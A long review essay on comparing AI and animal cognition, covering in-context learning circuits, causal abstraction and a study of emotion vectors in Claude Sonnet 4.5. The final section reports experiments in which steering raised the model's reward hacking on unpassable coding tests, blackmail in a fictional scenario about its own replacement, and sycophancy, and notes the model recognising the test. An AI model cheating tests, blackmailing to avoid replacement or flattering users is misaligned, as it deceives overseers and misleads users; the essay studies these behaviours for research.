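Even a well-defined ability is easy to mismeasure. *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) argues that AI researchers can learn from a century of mistakes in testing animals, which include both overestimating and underestimating their abilities.

Some tests suggest that dogs have object permanence, the ability to keep track of hidden objects, but one test made them seem to lack it. An experimenter hid a reward in a container, moved the container out of sight, left the reward in a new place and then showed the dog the empty container. Dogs often failed to find the reward. Later research found that the container distracted them and they followed it instead.

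Language models have made mistakes in arithmetic for a similarly incidental reason. They receive numbers as tokens, which can contain several digits. If software cuts numbers into groups of three digits from the left, 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7, but 12345 becomes 123 and 45. The groups do not line up by thousands and units, which makes the numbers harder to add. If it cuts from the right, 1234567 becomes 1, 234 and 567, and 12345 becomes 12 and 345, so the groups line up. This change alone greatly improved some models' arithmetic, which suggests that the format, and not an inability to add, caused some of their errors.

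The opposite mistake is to credit a system with an ability it does not have. Clever Hans, a horse famous in the early 1900s, answered sums by tapping a hoof, but he was responding to his owner's unintentional cues. Voudouris and colleagues compare Hans to image-recognition networks that perform as well as people on ordinary photographs but fail on pictures altered in ways people cannot see. They conclude that these networks rely mostly on superficial features such as texture.

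In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligences*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner is less sure that such failures reveal a difference in kind. He points out that image networks usually have to choose a label from a fixed list, even when no label fits the picture. People choosing from the same kind of list can often guess which label a network gave to a meaningless image. The network may have judged correctly what the image looks like but had no way to indicate that it isn't really that thing.

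Buckner's broader complaint is about "anthropofabulation", or holding other minds to an inflated standard of human performance. For example, critics who say that networks need far more training examples than people do may be undercounting the examples people get. An infant who plays with a toy for ten minutes sees it from many angles. At ten images per second, that is 6,000 examples, and the brain may replay them many times during sleep. This argument is more convincing for images than for text, since a child does not hear thousands of variations of each sentence.

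Haznitrama's results illustrate why human scores matter. The team wrote a text version of Raven's Progressive Matrices, a well-known reasoning test in which people find the missing item in a pattern. GPT-5 got 54 percent of the multiple-choice questions right, while the nine people who tried them averaged 43 percent. Without the human scores, GPT-5's result might look like a failure, since people average about 81 percent on the original picture version.

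DeepMind's protocol avoids this mistake by requiring human scores on every task, but its profiles can still lead to an unfair comparison. A system that scores below the human median in at least one of the ten faculties is not necessarily less general than a typical person. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all of them. Human abilities are positively correlated, so the true share is higher, but most people would still score below the median in at least one.

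### For and against a human list

The main advantage of a list of human abilities is that it lets us compare people with machines. An employer deciding which of them should do a task needs to describe both in the same terms. Prunty and colleagues profiled six AI systems on 18 capabilities taken from psychology, then asked 410 employees how important each capability was for their work. They present the results as a way to choose which uses of AI to try, not as a substitute for trying them.

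A human list also comes with decades of tests and a clear reference group, which *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) counts among the strengths of the Hendrycks team's approach. The tests are less useful than they seem, because models may have seen them, or similar ones, in training. Psychologists also designed many of them for people who share basic abilities, such as recognising everyday objects, that an AI system may lack. Researchers can write new questions that models haven't seen, but they must then establish again that the test measures what it should.

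A more serious objection is that a human list may divide a model's abilities in the wrong places. Working memory is the clearest case so far, because the limits on holding information and on using it differ between people and models. Defenders can reply that the human list helped researchers find this, since Haznitrama's team started with a distinction that psychologists had already made. They can add that benchmark data have not yet produced a better list. The number of factors changes with the models, the tests and the method, and the largest factor may mostly reflect the models' size or release date.

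Lists of human abilities may also leave out others that matter. Burnell and colleagues expect to add new abilities as they appear, as they have already done with text perception. This works for abilities that are easy to notice, such as generating images, but is less reliable for subtler ones, because tests based on human psychology can show that a system lacks a human ability but are unlikely to reveal an ability they don't measure.

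## In-context learning: a capacity first named in AI

In-context learning is the ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt, without any change to the weights. If a prompt reads "hot: cold, tall: short, early:", a language model will probably continue with "late". If it reads "hot: chaud, tall: grand, early:", the same model will probably switch to French. Researchers did not take this capacity from psychology. The definition only makes sense for a system whose weights stay fixed during use, whereas the connections in a brain keep changing.

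Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI brought the ability to wide attention in 2020 with their paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. Until then, developers had usually trained a model further on many examples of each new task. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 only to predict text, but it could do many tasks when its prompt included a few examples.

A deflationary explanation soon appeared, in which the model learns nothing from the examples and only recognises a task it already knows from training. Researchers tested this by changing the labels on the examples. In some tests, they scrambled the labels, so that some favourable film reviews were labelled "negative". Models still did better than one would expect if they depended on correct examples. In other tests, they replaced the labels with meaningless ones such as "0" and "1". Models still had some success, which is hard to explain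 by recognition alone, because models don't learn in training that "0" means a bad review. In 2023, Jane Pan and colleagues therefore divided the capacity into task recognition and task learning.

### Induction heads

The first mechanism that researchers proposed was the induction head, which Nelson Elhage and colleagues described in 2021. Suppose a text contains an unfamiliar name, made up of the tokens A and B, and later A appears again. The model predicts B as follows:

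1. In one layer, an attention head at B looks at the token just before it and copies information from it. The activations at B now record that B came after A.
2. In a later layer, a second head, the induction head, is at the second A. It searches for a position marked "came after A" and finds B.
3. The induction head copies B's identity to the current position, which makes B more probable as the next token.

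*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that this takes two layers because B and the second A share no information until the first head marks B. The procedure works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred in training.

Catherine Olsson and colleagues argued in 2022 that induction heads were the main mechanism of in-context learning. They measured a model's use of context by how much better it predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) describes the original evidence, which came from small models with one to three layers. These models became better at using context when induction heads formed during training, and removing those heads made them worse at it. Induction heads remain a standard example in the field, and *Understanding AI from the Inside*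 (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses them as a case study in three parts of the survey.

### Function vectors

Copying cannot fully explain this, because the word "late" does not appear in the prompt about opposites. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) found a second mechanism, in which a small number of attention heads carry a compact representation of the task.

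To find these heads, researchers record each head's average output over many prompts that demonstrate a task. They then shuffle the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrates anything, and put the average output back into one head at a time. The heads that matter are those that make the correct answer much more probable again. The function vector for a task is the sum of these heads' average outputs:

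function vector for task t = Σ (average output of head h on prompts for t), summed over the selected heads

Adding the vector for opposites to a prompt containing only the word "early" makes the model more likely to answer "late". This is a form of steering, which researchers have also done with vectors for emotions. Todd and colleagues found that function vectors also worked in ordinary prose, which is quite unlike the lists they came from. The vectors often contained information about which answers were possible, such as French words, but that information was not enough to reconstruct the vectors. Adding two vectors together produced, to some extent, a vector for a combined task.

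Roee Hendel and colleagues found similar "task vectors" at about the same time. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) compared the two in Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion weights and concluded that both carry similar information about the task. Vectors that worked tended to come from the colon just before the answer, which suggests that the models form a usable representation of the task only at that point.

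### Which heads matter

Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. They scored every head on both mechanisms and took the top 2 percent for each. In seven models the two groups shared no heads, and in the other five they overlapped by 5 to 15 percent. The scores were still related, since function-vector heads in most models ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on the induction score.

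They then disabled heads by replacing their outputs with an average, and gave the models 19 tasks with ten examples each. Disabling function-vector heads greatly reduced accuracy. Disabling induction heads also did some harm, but not when the researchers spared those that were also among the top function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion weights, disabling the remaining induction heads then did about as little harm as disabling random heads. Earlier researchers had probably mistaken the effect of disabling function-vector heads for an effect of disabling induction heads.

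The 2022 measure gave a different result. In models with more than 345 million weights, induction heads mattered more for the improvement between the 50th and the 500th token, although the difference shrank as models grew. Researchers had used "in-context learning" for both measures, but the two depended on different heads. Psychologists would treat a similar pattern in patients with brain damage as a reason to distinguish two abilities. Yin and Steinhardt recommend reserving "in-context learning" for learning from examples and using another name for the 2022 measure. This is a good recommendation because a model could get better at predicting a long text just by picking up its names and subject.

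The two kinds of head are also connected in training. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads started as induction heads, but none changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction heads are a simpler early version, which models need to have before they can develop the more complex function-vector heads. Alternatively, some heads may serve both functions, as brain circuits do in the theory of neural reuse. But function-vector heads with low induction scores were also important, which is hard to explain if their mechanism is partly induction. A more direct test would be to remove induction heads during training and see whether function-vector heads still develop.

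### One capacity or several

Task recognition and task learning also seem to involve different heads. In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) studied models with up to 34 billion weights. They scored each head on how strongly its output pointed towards the possible labels as a group, such as "positive" and "negative", and on how far it favoured the correct label over the others. The heads that scored highly on the first measure were largely different from those that scored highly on the second. Recognition heads moved the model's activations towards the set of labels, while learning heads turned them towards the correct one.

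Induction heads aligned more closely with recognition heads than with learning heads. The top 10 percent of induction heads corresponded to roughly the top 20 percent of recognition heads but only the top 50 percent of learning heads. Yang and colleagues conclude that their division unifies the earlier findings, and they cite Yin and Steinhardt for a strong overlap between induction heads and function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt found little overlap among the top heads, only a correlation between the scores, so the findings fit together less neatly than Yang and colleagues conclude. The choice of tasks may explain part of the difference, because Yang and colleagues mainly used classification, where the right label has usually appeared in the examples and an induction head can copy it.

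*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes "symbolic induction heads", which continue an abstract pattern instead of a sequence of particular tokens, and whose outputs can be regarded as function vectors.

The clearest evidence for separate mechanisms comes from much simpler networks. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer models on sequences from random processes with ten states, in which the next state depended only on the current one. A model can predict such a sequence in two ways. It can predict from what has usually followed the current state earlier in the sequence, which works for any process. Or it can identify which of its training processes produced the sequence and use what it has stored about that process, which works only for processes it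 was trained on.

Models trained on few processes learned to identify them, and models trained on many learned the general method. A model trained on an intermediate number could learn the general method first and later stop using it. The general method used an induction head, while identification used a circuit that summarised the whole sequence. Each method also had a cruder version, based only on how often each state occurred, making four circuits in all.

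Both kinds of model adapt to the context when the process is familiar, so someone who tested them only on familiar processes might credit them with the same capacity. Testing them on an unfamiliar process would reveal the difference. That test is not always conclusive, because Gibson and colleagues showed that the second type of circuit can also handle new processes under some conditions. Two mechanisms can therefore produce the same capacity within one type of network, a small case of multiple realisation.

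A single task may divide further. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that a circuit found with one version of a task often fails on another, for example when the sentences are passive instead of active.

In-context learning therefore looks like several capacities, and researchers have begun to split the term. The broad term is still useful for predicting that examples in a prompt will help, but task learning is more relevant to whether a model can pick up a task unlike anything in its training. It is less clear how far the findings about heads apply to today's leading models, because Yin and Steinhardt's largest model had 7 billion weights and the relative importance of the two mechanisms was still changing with model size.

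### When a functional description is true of a network

Causal abstraction is a formal account of when a functional description of a network, such as "the model recognises the task", is true. It is relevant to the dispute over whether functional explanation is independent of mechanism, because researchers can use it to state a functional hypothesis first and then test it against the network's parts.

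Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, set out a method with three elements:

- The high-level model is the hypothesis, written as a few variables and rules for computing each one from the others.
- The alignment specifies which activations in the network correspond to each variable.
- An interchange intervention takes the activations for one variable from a run on a "source" input and inserts them into a run on a "base" input.

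Suppose a network adds three numbers, a + b + c. One hypothesis, the high-level model, is that it first computes S = a + b and then adds c. With the base input (1, 2, 3), the network outputs 6. With the source input (4, 5, 6), S is 9. If we set S to 9 while the high-level model processes the base input, it outputs 9 + 3 = 12. If the hypothesis is right, copying the network's activations for S from the source run into the base run should also change its output from 6 to 12.

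One swap is not enough. In this example, every number in the source is 3 higher than in the base, so an output of 12 would fit any hypothesis on which the network adds two of the numbers first. A source of (2, 4, 8) separates the possibilities:

| What the swapped activations supply | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (2, 4, 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that affects the answer | 6 | 6 |
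| a | 9 | 7 |
| b | 9 | 8 |
| c | 9 | 11 |
| a + b | 12 | 9 |
| a + c | 12 | 12 |
| b + c | 12 | 13 |
| a + b + c | 15 | 14 |

Researchers therefore test many pairs of inputs and calculate the interchange intervention accuracy:

accuracy = pairs for which the network and the high-level model give the same output after the swap / all pairs tested

Unlike a linear probe, an interchange intervention succeeds only if the network uses the information. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) shows that causal mediation analysis, the general method used to find function vectors, is a special case of causal abstraction, the theory behind interchange interventions.

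A perfect match on every possible intervention would make the high-level model exactly true of the network. Researchers who study large models generally aim for an approximate match, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes. For example, in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) trained GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers, to add three numbers from 1 to 10, and tested seven hypotheses about what each layer represents.

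Up to layer 4, the network kept the three numbers separate, and by layer 11 it had added them all. In between, no informative hypothesis was fully accurate. Of the three hypotheses about partial sums, a + b did best, probably because the network has access to a, but not c, when it processes b. Pîslar and colleagues concluded that the network represents different quantities for different inputs, and combined several high-level models to describe it. The combined description was more accurate, but accuracy traded off against the number of inputs explained.

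The hypothesis that a layer holds the complete sum had perfect accuracy at every layer, even those where no addition had taken place, because swapping all the network's information about the three numbers also swaps the answer. Likewise, the a + b row of the table is consistent with activations that hold either a and b separately or their sum. High accuracy shows that the selected activations carry the relevant information to the output, but not that the network has already done the calculation.

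### Can any algorithm fit any network?

A network may spread one variable over many neurons. To find it, researchers usually rotate the coordinates of the activation space until the variable lies along a few of the new axes. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) uses such a method to argue that the language model Llama uses ordinary base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts, such as months. A rotation is a linear function, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require the alignment to be linear.

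Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that this freedom makes the definition trivial. If an alignment can be any reversible function, any algorithm for a task can be mapped perfectly onto any network that solves it. The proof assumes that the possible inputs are countable, that each layer preserves all the information in the input and could still lead to any output, and that the network has room for the steps of the algorithm. Roughly, if a layer preserves everything about the input, a complicated enough alignment can recover the input and run the algorithm itself.

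Their experiments went further than the theorem because they included networks that could not do the task, which was to complete sentences like "Anna and Tom found a key, and Tom gave it to" with the right name. The proposed algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded the order of the names. When another neural network served as the alignment, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100 percent even in language models with random weights. These models had learned nothing, so the alignment must have supplied the ability. Linear alignments followed the model's real progress during training much more closely.

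Researchers could therefore allow only linear alignments, but they might then miss variables that a network represents in some other way. Small recurrent networks, an older type that processes a sequence one step at a time, sometimes use non-linear representations. Sutter and colleagues conclude that researchers can learn nothing from causal abstraction without an assumption about how networks encode information.

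Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem. They compare it to older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who claimed that on a loose enough definition almost any physical object implements almost any computation. They reply that a network can implement an algorithm without being explained by it. Even a very complicated alignment gives us, in principle, a way to control the network, so they are willing to say that the network implements the algorithm. But the algorithm may be a bad explanation, because we usually want an explanation to help us predict what a system will do with new inputs or after more training.

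Suppose a child is shown two shapes and two faces and can say whether both pairs match or both differ. If she does this by comparing within each pair and then comparing the results, she should be able to do the same with arrows pointing up or down. If she can't, that algorithm was a poor explanation of her success. By the same standard, a good alignment should work for inputs that researchers didn't use to find it.

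One of Sutter and colleagues' results supports this reply. Their alignment did well on new sentences with familiar names but had low accuracy on sentences with new names, so whether the alignment generalises depends on how different the new inputs are. Geiger, Harding and Icard also suggest that the theorem's alignments were strikingly hard to find in practice, but this was true of only one of the algorithms Sutter and colleagues tried, and the search worked very well for the others.

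The reply gives researchers a reason to reject a contrived alignment, but no general rule about which alignments to allow. Geiger, Harding and Icard expect the right restrictions to vary with the kind of system and task. They say that nobody has yet found a non-linear causal variable in a pretrained large language model, which makes linear alignments a reasonable starting point there. Researchers who make claims about what a model computes should still state which alignments they allowed and how they tested the result on new inputs.

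### Marr's levels in language models

Causal abstraction can relate any two descriptions of a system, one more detailed than the other. Marr's scheme has exactly three levels, and researchers who apply it to language models must decide what belongs to each. Angelou (2025), in *Three Levels for Large Language Model Cognition*, argues that the scheme is useful but is a "leaky abstraction", because researchers usually have to justify where they draw the line between levels.

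At the computational level, one could correctly describe the same response as predicting the next token, following a user's instructions, or giving the opposite of a word. The algorithmic level is also ambiguous, since both the training procedure and the trained model are algorithms.

Researchers disagree about what counts as implementation. Angelou counts hardware as implementation, and treats a mathematical analysis of how the transformer, the standard design for language models, processes tokens as a computational explanation. Kelly, in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, counts both the hardware and the transformer's architecture as implementation. This affects how to classify an induction head, which finds an earlier match and copies what followed it. That procedure is clearly an algorithm, but the particular head that carries it out is part of the implementation if the network counts as implementation,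 and part of the algorithm if only the hardware does.

McClamrock proposes asking Marr's questions at every level of organisation, so we don't have to choose between levels. We can ask what the whole model does with the examples in its prompt, then what an induction head contributes, then how a chip carries out the head's arithmetic. Most explanations of in-context learning can leave out the chip, but some explanations of a model's output must include it, because chips round numbers and the errors sometimes add up.

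## Functional emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Adding a function vector to a model's activations can make it answer with opposites. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, Claude's developer, used the same kind of steering to study emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model that newer versions have since replaced. They took their terms from human psychology, whereas in-context learning got its name from AI research. They reported that the model represents emotions such as desperation and calm, and that these representations affect how often it cheats at programming or resorts to blackmail.

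They call the phenomenon "functional emotions", defined as "patterns of expression and behavior modeled after humans under the influence of an emotion", which arise from abstract representations of emotion concepts. They stress that functional emotions may work quite differently from human emotions and do not imply that the model feels anything. They also do not claim that the network gives emotions a special status. A model trained on human text presumably also represents hunger and tiredness, but as an assistant it expresses enthusiasm or concern much more often.

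### Making the vectors

The researchers listed 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless". For each emotion, Sonnet 4.5 wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, such as a chef receiving a harsh review, for a total of about 205,000 stories. The researchers told it not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the emotion through what the characters did, said and thought.

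The researchers then ran the stories back through the model and turned its activations into one vector per emotion:

1. They averaged the activations over each story, starting at the 50th token, by which point the emotion should be clear, and then over all the stories for that emotion.
2. They subtracted the average for all the emotions, which removes whatever the stories have in common.
3. They ran emotionally neutral dialogues through the model, found the main directions in which its activations varied (enough to account for half the variation), and removed those directions from the vectors.

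If m is the average for one emotion, m̄ is the average for all of them, and p₁, p₂ and so on are the neutral directions, then

emotion vector = (m − m̄) − Σ [(m − m̄) · pₖ] pₖ

The researchers measured an emotion at a given point in a text by calculating how far the activations there pointed along that emotion's vector. Most of the results come from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network.

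The vectors responded to the right kinds of passage in ordinary documents, but they might have been responding only to words that tend to accompany an emotion. The researchers therefore wrote prompts in which only a number changed. In one, a user reports taking a dose of Tylenol (paracetamol) for back pain. As the dose rose to life-threatening levels, the activation of "afraid" increased and that of "calm" decreased. In another, a user feels great after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams and asks for help getting more. Early layers showed no clear difference between the two doses, but in later layers "terrified" was more active for the higher one. Because the user was cheerful in both cases, this difference reflected the danger rather than the user's mood.

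### Preferences

Sofroniew and colleagues next tested whether the vectors affect the model's stated preferences. They wrote 64 activities and had the model choose between the activities in every pair, presented in both orders, for a total of 4,032 comparisons. They used the choices to calculate an Elo score for each activity, like those used to rate chess players. Being trusted with something important scored 2465, formatting data into tables scored 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583.

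They also measured how active each emotion vector was while the model read about each activity. The activation of "blissful" correlated with an activity's score at 0.71, and that of "hostile" at −0.74. These correlations could arise because pleasant activities have pleasant descriptions. The researchers therefore added emotion vectors to the activations while the model read half of the activities, but not the other half. Adding "blissful" raised the scores of the steered activities by an average of 212 points, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. By the usual chess formula, an activity that gained 212 points over an equally rated rival would win about 77 percent of the time, and one that lost 303 would win about 15 percent. Across the 35 vectors they tried, the effect of adding a vector closely tracked its original correlation with the scores (r = 0.85).

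So the vectors influence the model's choices. However, adding the "hostile" vector to the words that describe an activity could change how the model interprets the activity, as well as how much the model favours it. The later experiments are less open to this objection, because the researchers steered the model throughout a task.

### Cheating, blackmail and flattery

One set of experiments used seven programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. The model could admit this or cheat ("reward hacking"), for example by writing code that worked only for the test cases. As steering went from strongly against "desperate" to strongly towards it, the rate of cheating rose from about 5 to about 70 percent. The same change in steering for "calm" lowered the rate from about 65 to about 10 percent.

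In the blackmail test, the model plays an email assistant at a fictional company. It learns from emails that the company is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The researchers used an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 because the finished model was too good at recognising this scenario as a test and never resorted to blackmail.

The table compares one version of the blackmail test with one of the programming tasks, which was to add up a list of numbers impossibly fast. The steering was fairly gentle, at 5 percent of the typical size of the activations.

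| Steering | Blackmail | Cheating on the list task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |

Steering with the "desperate" vector can change what the model does without first changing its tone. In the paper's example, the model cheated while its written reasoning stayed methodical and showed no sign of emotion. This counts against a possible deflationary explanation, that steering makes the model write like a desperate character and the cheating follows from the melodramatic text. Steering away from "calm", however, did make the model write things like "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT."

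Other emotions had less predictable effects. Steering towards "happy" and towards "sad" both reduced blackmail, so the effect did not depend only on whether the emotion was positive or negative. Reducing "nervous" increased blackmail, apparently because the model expressed fewer moral reservations.

The third behaviour was sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. Steering towards "happy", "loving" or "calm" made the model more sycophantic, and steering away from them made it harsher. When a user claimed to paint disasters before they happened, the unsteered model politely suggested coincidence and proposed a test. When steered towards "loving", it called the paintings a "profound gift". A developer who steers a model towards "calm" to prevent cheating might therefore also make it more sycophantic.

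### Other models

Some of these findings extend beyond Claude. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) made similar vectors for two much smaller models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. In Sonnet 4.5, the main dimension along which the vectors differed correlated at 0.81 with people's ratings of each emotion's valence, meaning how pleasant it is. For the two smaller models, the highest correlations at any layer were 0.76 and 0.83, though choosing the best layer makes the match look stronger. Gemma represented valence in its early layers and then largely lost it, whereas Apertus represented it only in the second half of the network.

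The results for arousal, the intensity of an emotion, were weaker. The second dimension correlated with human ratings at 0.66 in Sonnet 4.5. In the smaller models, the correlation reached 0.45 at best with stories written by Gemma, and only 0.21 with stories written by Apertus. Part of what such vectors capture therefore depends on which model wrote the stories.

Van der Ben and colleagues did not try steering, but *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that steering with emotion vectors changed the behaviour of models with 124 million to 3 billion weights. However, subtracting the average from the raw activations, as Anthropic had done, did not produce vectors organised by valence in any of these models. Steering also made one model produce Chinese and another emoji, which shows that it can disturb a network in ways unrelated to emotion.

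### Survival circuits or emotion states

Neuroscientists had already argued about whether to use emotion words for animals. A rat that has learned to expect a shock after a tone will freeze when it hears the tone, and researchers usually call this learning "fear conditioning". In *Rethinking the Emotional Brain*, Joseph LeDoux (2012) proposed describing such behaviour in terms of "survival circuits" instead. These brain circuits detect and respond to challenges and opportunities, and they support defence, feeding, fluid balance, temperature regulation and reproduction.

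Survival circuits do not correspond neatly to emotion words. LeDoux's list has no circuit for anger, for example, because animals attack to protect themselves, to compete for mates and to catch prey, and these probably depend on different circuits. An active survival circuit puts the whole animal into a state of arousal and focused attention. In LeDoux's account, people feel fear when they become conscious of such a state and label it, and an animal might be in the state without feeling anything. LeDoux therefore reserves "fear" for the feeling. In *As soon as there was life, there was danger* (2022), he maintains that humans inherited a defensive survival circuit from other mammals, not a fear circuit.

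Anderson and Adolphs (2014), in *A Framework for Studying Emotions Across Phylogeny*, keep the word "emotion" but redefine it as a state of the central nervous system that certain stimuli trigger and that in turn causes behaviour, bodily changes and changes in thinking. This definition lets scientists study emotions in other species, which would be impossible if emotions were feelings, because only people can report feelings. Scientists have already learned a great deal about vision from animals without explaining the conscious experience of seeing. Anderson and Adolphs look for four features that emotion states have in general (valence, scalability, persistence and generalisation) rather than asking whether a fly has fear.

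The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett (2019) objects that this approach begins by assuming that emotions exist across the animal kingdom. She thinks most of what such researchers write about the neurobiology of emotion would mean much the same if they replaced "emotion" with "bodily control". *Animal emotion* points out that different definitions of emotion give different answers about which animals have it.

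Sonnet 4.5 has no body to feed or keep warm, so it has nothing quite like a survival circuit. Its vectors are closer to the concepts people use to label their states, which are the other half of LeDoux's account. LeDoux notes that English has more than 30 words for degrees of fear, and doubts that specific emotions could exist without such words. The model has separate vectors for "afraid", "panicked" and "terrified", but nobody has shown that it has an underlying state for them to label. On LeDoux's view, calling any of these vectors fear would be a mistake.

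### The four features

The model is more likely to meet Anderson and Adolphs's definition, because it does not require feelings. Their criterion of valence comes from Darwin, who observed that opposite emotions produce opposite behaviour, as when an animal approaches or withdraws. The vectors meet this criterion fairly well. Pleasant and unpleasant emotions lie at opposite ends of the vectors' main dimension, and steering towards them moves the model's preferences in opposite directions. The arrangement of the vectors is weak evidence, because Sofroniew and colleagues expect that analysing the emotion words alone might reveal a similar arrangement. The effect on preferences is better evidence, though the blackmail results show that valence does not predict everything the model does.

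An emotion state is scalable if it comes in degrees. The response to the Tylenol dose varies in this way, as does cheating, which rises steadily as steering towards "desperate" increases. Anderson and Adolphs add that a stronger emotion can produce a different kind of behaviour. An octopus relies on camouflage when a threat is distant but squirts ink and flees when the threat is close. Steering towards "angry" had a similar effect. A moderate amount made blackmail more common, but a large amount made the model tell the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its leverage. However, the model's behaviour changed because researchers forced its activations to unusual values, whereas an octopus responds to a real threat.

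If a state generalises, many different stimuli should produce it and it should have many effects. The "desperate" vector is active when a user faces eviction, when tests keep failing and when the model is running out of tokens, and steering with it affects both cheating and blackmail. A state that arises in one situation should also affect behaviour in another. For example, honeybees responded more pessimistically to an ambiguous smell after experimenters had shaken them vigorously. Steering cannot test for this carry-over, because the experimenter supplies the state directly. Researchers would have to check whether a model that has just failed a series of programming tests becomes more likely to cheat at something unrelated.

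Persistence is the feature the model most clearly lacks, at least as a continuous internal state. Repeated puffs of air make fruit flies more active for some time after the puffs stop, and a person who gets terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the model's emotion vectors instead track whichever emotion is relevant to the current or upcoming words. When the model writes a story, the vectors track the character's emotions and may then return to tracking the assistant's.

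The researchers also looked for a lasting state directly. They trained a probe on dialogues in which characters expressed an emotion, hid it or talked about something else. On new dialogues of the same kinds, the probe picked the right emotion out of 15 between 39 and 83 percent of the time, against about 7 percent by chance. But on ordinary documents it responded weakly, and mostly to passages with little emotional content. They concluded that it had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues. A lasting state might still exist in a form the probe could not detect.

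They suggest that persistence may be the wrong thing to expect of a language model. A brain has to sustain a state through continuous activity, whereas a model can use attention to look back at whatever caused the emotion. Some effects do carry forward. If a user says that a marriage has been going badly and then describes an anniversary party, the "happy" representation in later layers stays weaker throughout the description than it does when the same description follows news that the marriage has been going well.

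This is a good reply if persistence is a functional requirement, because an event then only needs to have lasting effects, however the system produces them. But it also makes the requirement easy to meet. The fly keeps running around after the puffs of air have stopped, whereas the bad news is still in the model's input, as the phone number was. A better test would block the model's attention to the original passage and check whether the mood still affected its answers.

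### Inducing emotions by prompt alone

A more traditional method is to treat the model like a participant in a psychology experiment. In *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models*, Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues found that stories of trauma raised GPT-4's self-reported anxiety and that mindfulness exercises then partly reduced it.

Magdalena Wekenborg and colleagues extended this approach in a 2026 study in *The Lancet Digital Health*. According to TU Dresden's *Advancing research on the human mind* (2026), they used standard prompts to induce seven states (anxiety, fear, anger, disgust, sadness, worry and stress) in six models, including GPT-4o and several versions of Llama. The models then filled in rating scales like those psychologists give to people. The ratings rose after the prompts and fell after instructions for a calming exercise. After a sadness prompt,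 a model also tended to complete unrelated sentences more negatively, as people with depression do.

The sentence completions are the most interesting result because they resemble the shaken bees' response to an ambiguous smell. They also come from an ordinary prompt, with no manipulation of activations. But the evidence is limited because the team measured this bias in only one model and repeated each condition only five times, as the neurosurgeon Héctor Aceituno Cea points out in Science Media Centre Spain's *A study shows that some AI models can simulate emotions*. Sadness, anger and disgust also stayed above their original levels after the exercise. But a neutral text reduced the ratings much less than the exercise did, so the fall was not just an effect of time.

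It is harder to say what the ratings measure. Psychologists designed the scales for people who can report how they feel, but a model that has just read a sad text may output "9 out of 10" because that is a likely continuation of the text. Wekenborg acknowledged in an interview with Nautilus that a model might recognise the experiment and try to please the researchers. She compared her method to behaviourism and Anthropic's to the arrival of brain imaging.

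Another advantage of Anthropic's method over most brain imaging is that the researchers could change the representations as well as observe them. But the strongest results from Sonnet 4.5 depend on artificial steering, while Wekenborg and colleagues induced a mood by natural means without looking inside the models. Researchers could combine the two approaches by inducing sadness with a prompt, removing the "sad" vector and checking whether the negative completions disappear.

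### Concepts, characters or states

Critics can accept every result from Sonnet 4.5 and still deny that it has emotions of any kind. The emotion vectors come from stories about fictional people, and the model uses the same ones for the user, for characters and for itself. It does distinguish the current speaker's emotions from the other party's, but it does this in the same way when the speakers are labelled "Person 1" and "Person 2". The vectors also respond similarly in the base model, before developers train it to be an assistant. This suggests that they represent what the model knows about emotions rather than a state it is in, much as a novelist can use the concept of desperation to write a desperate character without being desperate.

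Sofroniew and colleagues largely accept this description. They recommend interpreting their results as evidence that the model represents emotion concepts, which they think it learned to predict what people in its training texts would do. But they reject calling this "just" character simulation. The model does all its work by playing the assistant, so whatever makes the character cheat makes the model cheat. Unlike a novelist's desperate character, the assistant can also take real actions, such as sending an email.

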